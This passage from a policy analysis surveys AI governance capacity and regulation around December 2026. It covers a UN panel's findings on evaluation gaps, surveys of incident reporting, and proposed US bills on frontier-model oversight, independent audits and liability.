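The United Nations panel counts dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, and finds that they rarely measure their real-world effects. Evaluation methods are underdeveloped, and institutions that could assess AI independently are only beginning to form. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise and computing power to assess the most capable models. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

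Other surveys of governments found similar gaps. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Almost all the bodies that evaluate AI in these jurisdictions lack the power to act on their findings.

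A government's capacity may determine its priorities before anyone discusses them. A country without access to the best models can't test them for dangerous capabilities, but it can audit the hiring tools its employers use and retrain its workers. Its government might therefore concentrate on present harms even if it feared catastrophe more, and would depend on other countries to test the models.

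Regulators could produce some of the missing evidence. For example, if a government introduced bias audits in banking a year before introducing them in insurance, researchers could compare how hiring changed in the two industries. This wouldn't work for catastrophes, where the best available measure is whether a safeguard stops realistic attacks in tests.

### What rules required by December 2026

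Rules have advanced furthest on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write safety frameworks, follow them and make them public. California requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. None of the other 19 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a similar binding requirement.

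Three proposals in the US Congress would add federal rules, but none was law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
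|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Draft for discussion, with one Republican backer | Senate bill by Adam Schiff | House bill by Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards and power to block release | Approval required before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
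| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Regulator may require them | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Although the act's main purpose is to control the most advanced models, its provisions for outside testing and liability could help reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines an earlier blueprint for such rules, identifies two likely weak points. The first is the requirement to assess models before release, which depends on the responsible agency having enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Because there are only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. The second is liability,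 which would attach consequences to breaches of the remaining duties but is hard to turn from a principle into a workable legal standard.

Help for workers has had less success. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, combined safety rules for advanced models with a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the draft's core provisions on overseeing frontier models as the original FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* lists independent audits and transparency reports as that bill's main requirements. This may be a small example of concern about catastrophe displacing attention to a present harm, or the sponsors may simply have split a 269-page draft into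 parts that could pass.

Outside audits have the broadest support. In a letter to the Senate that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits, binding safety standards set by the government, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause as well as the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. They justified these measures mainly by citing catastrophic risk, though they also mentioned products that endanger users. They did not mention discrimination or lost jobs, so the audits they asked for might not cover either.

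Developers may have to hire auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told the leading companies to do so by 31 December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.
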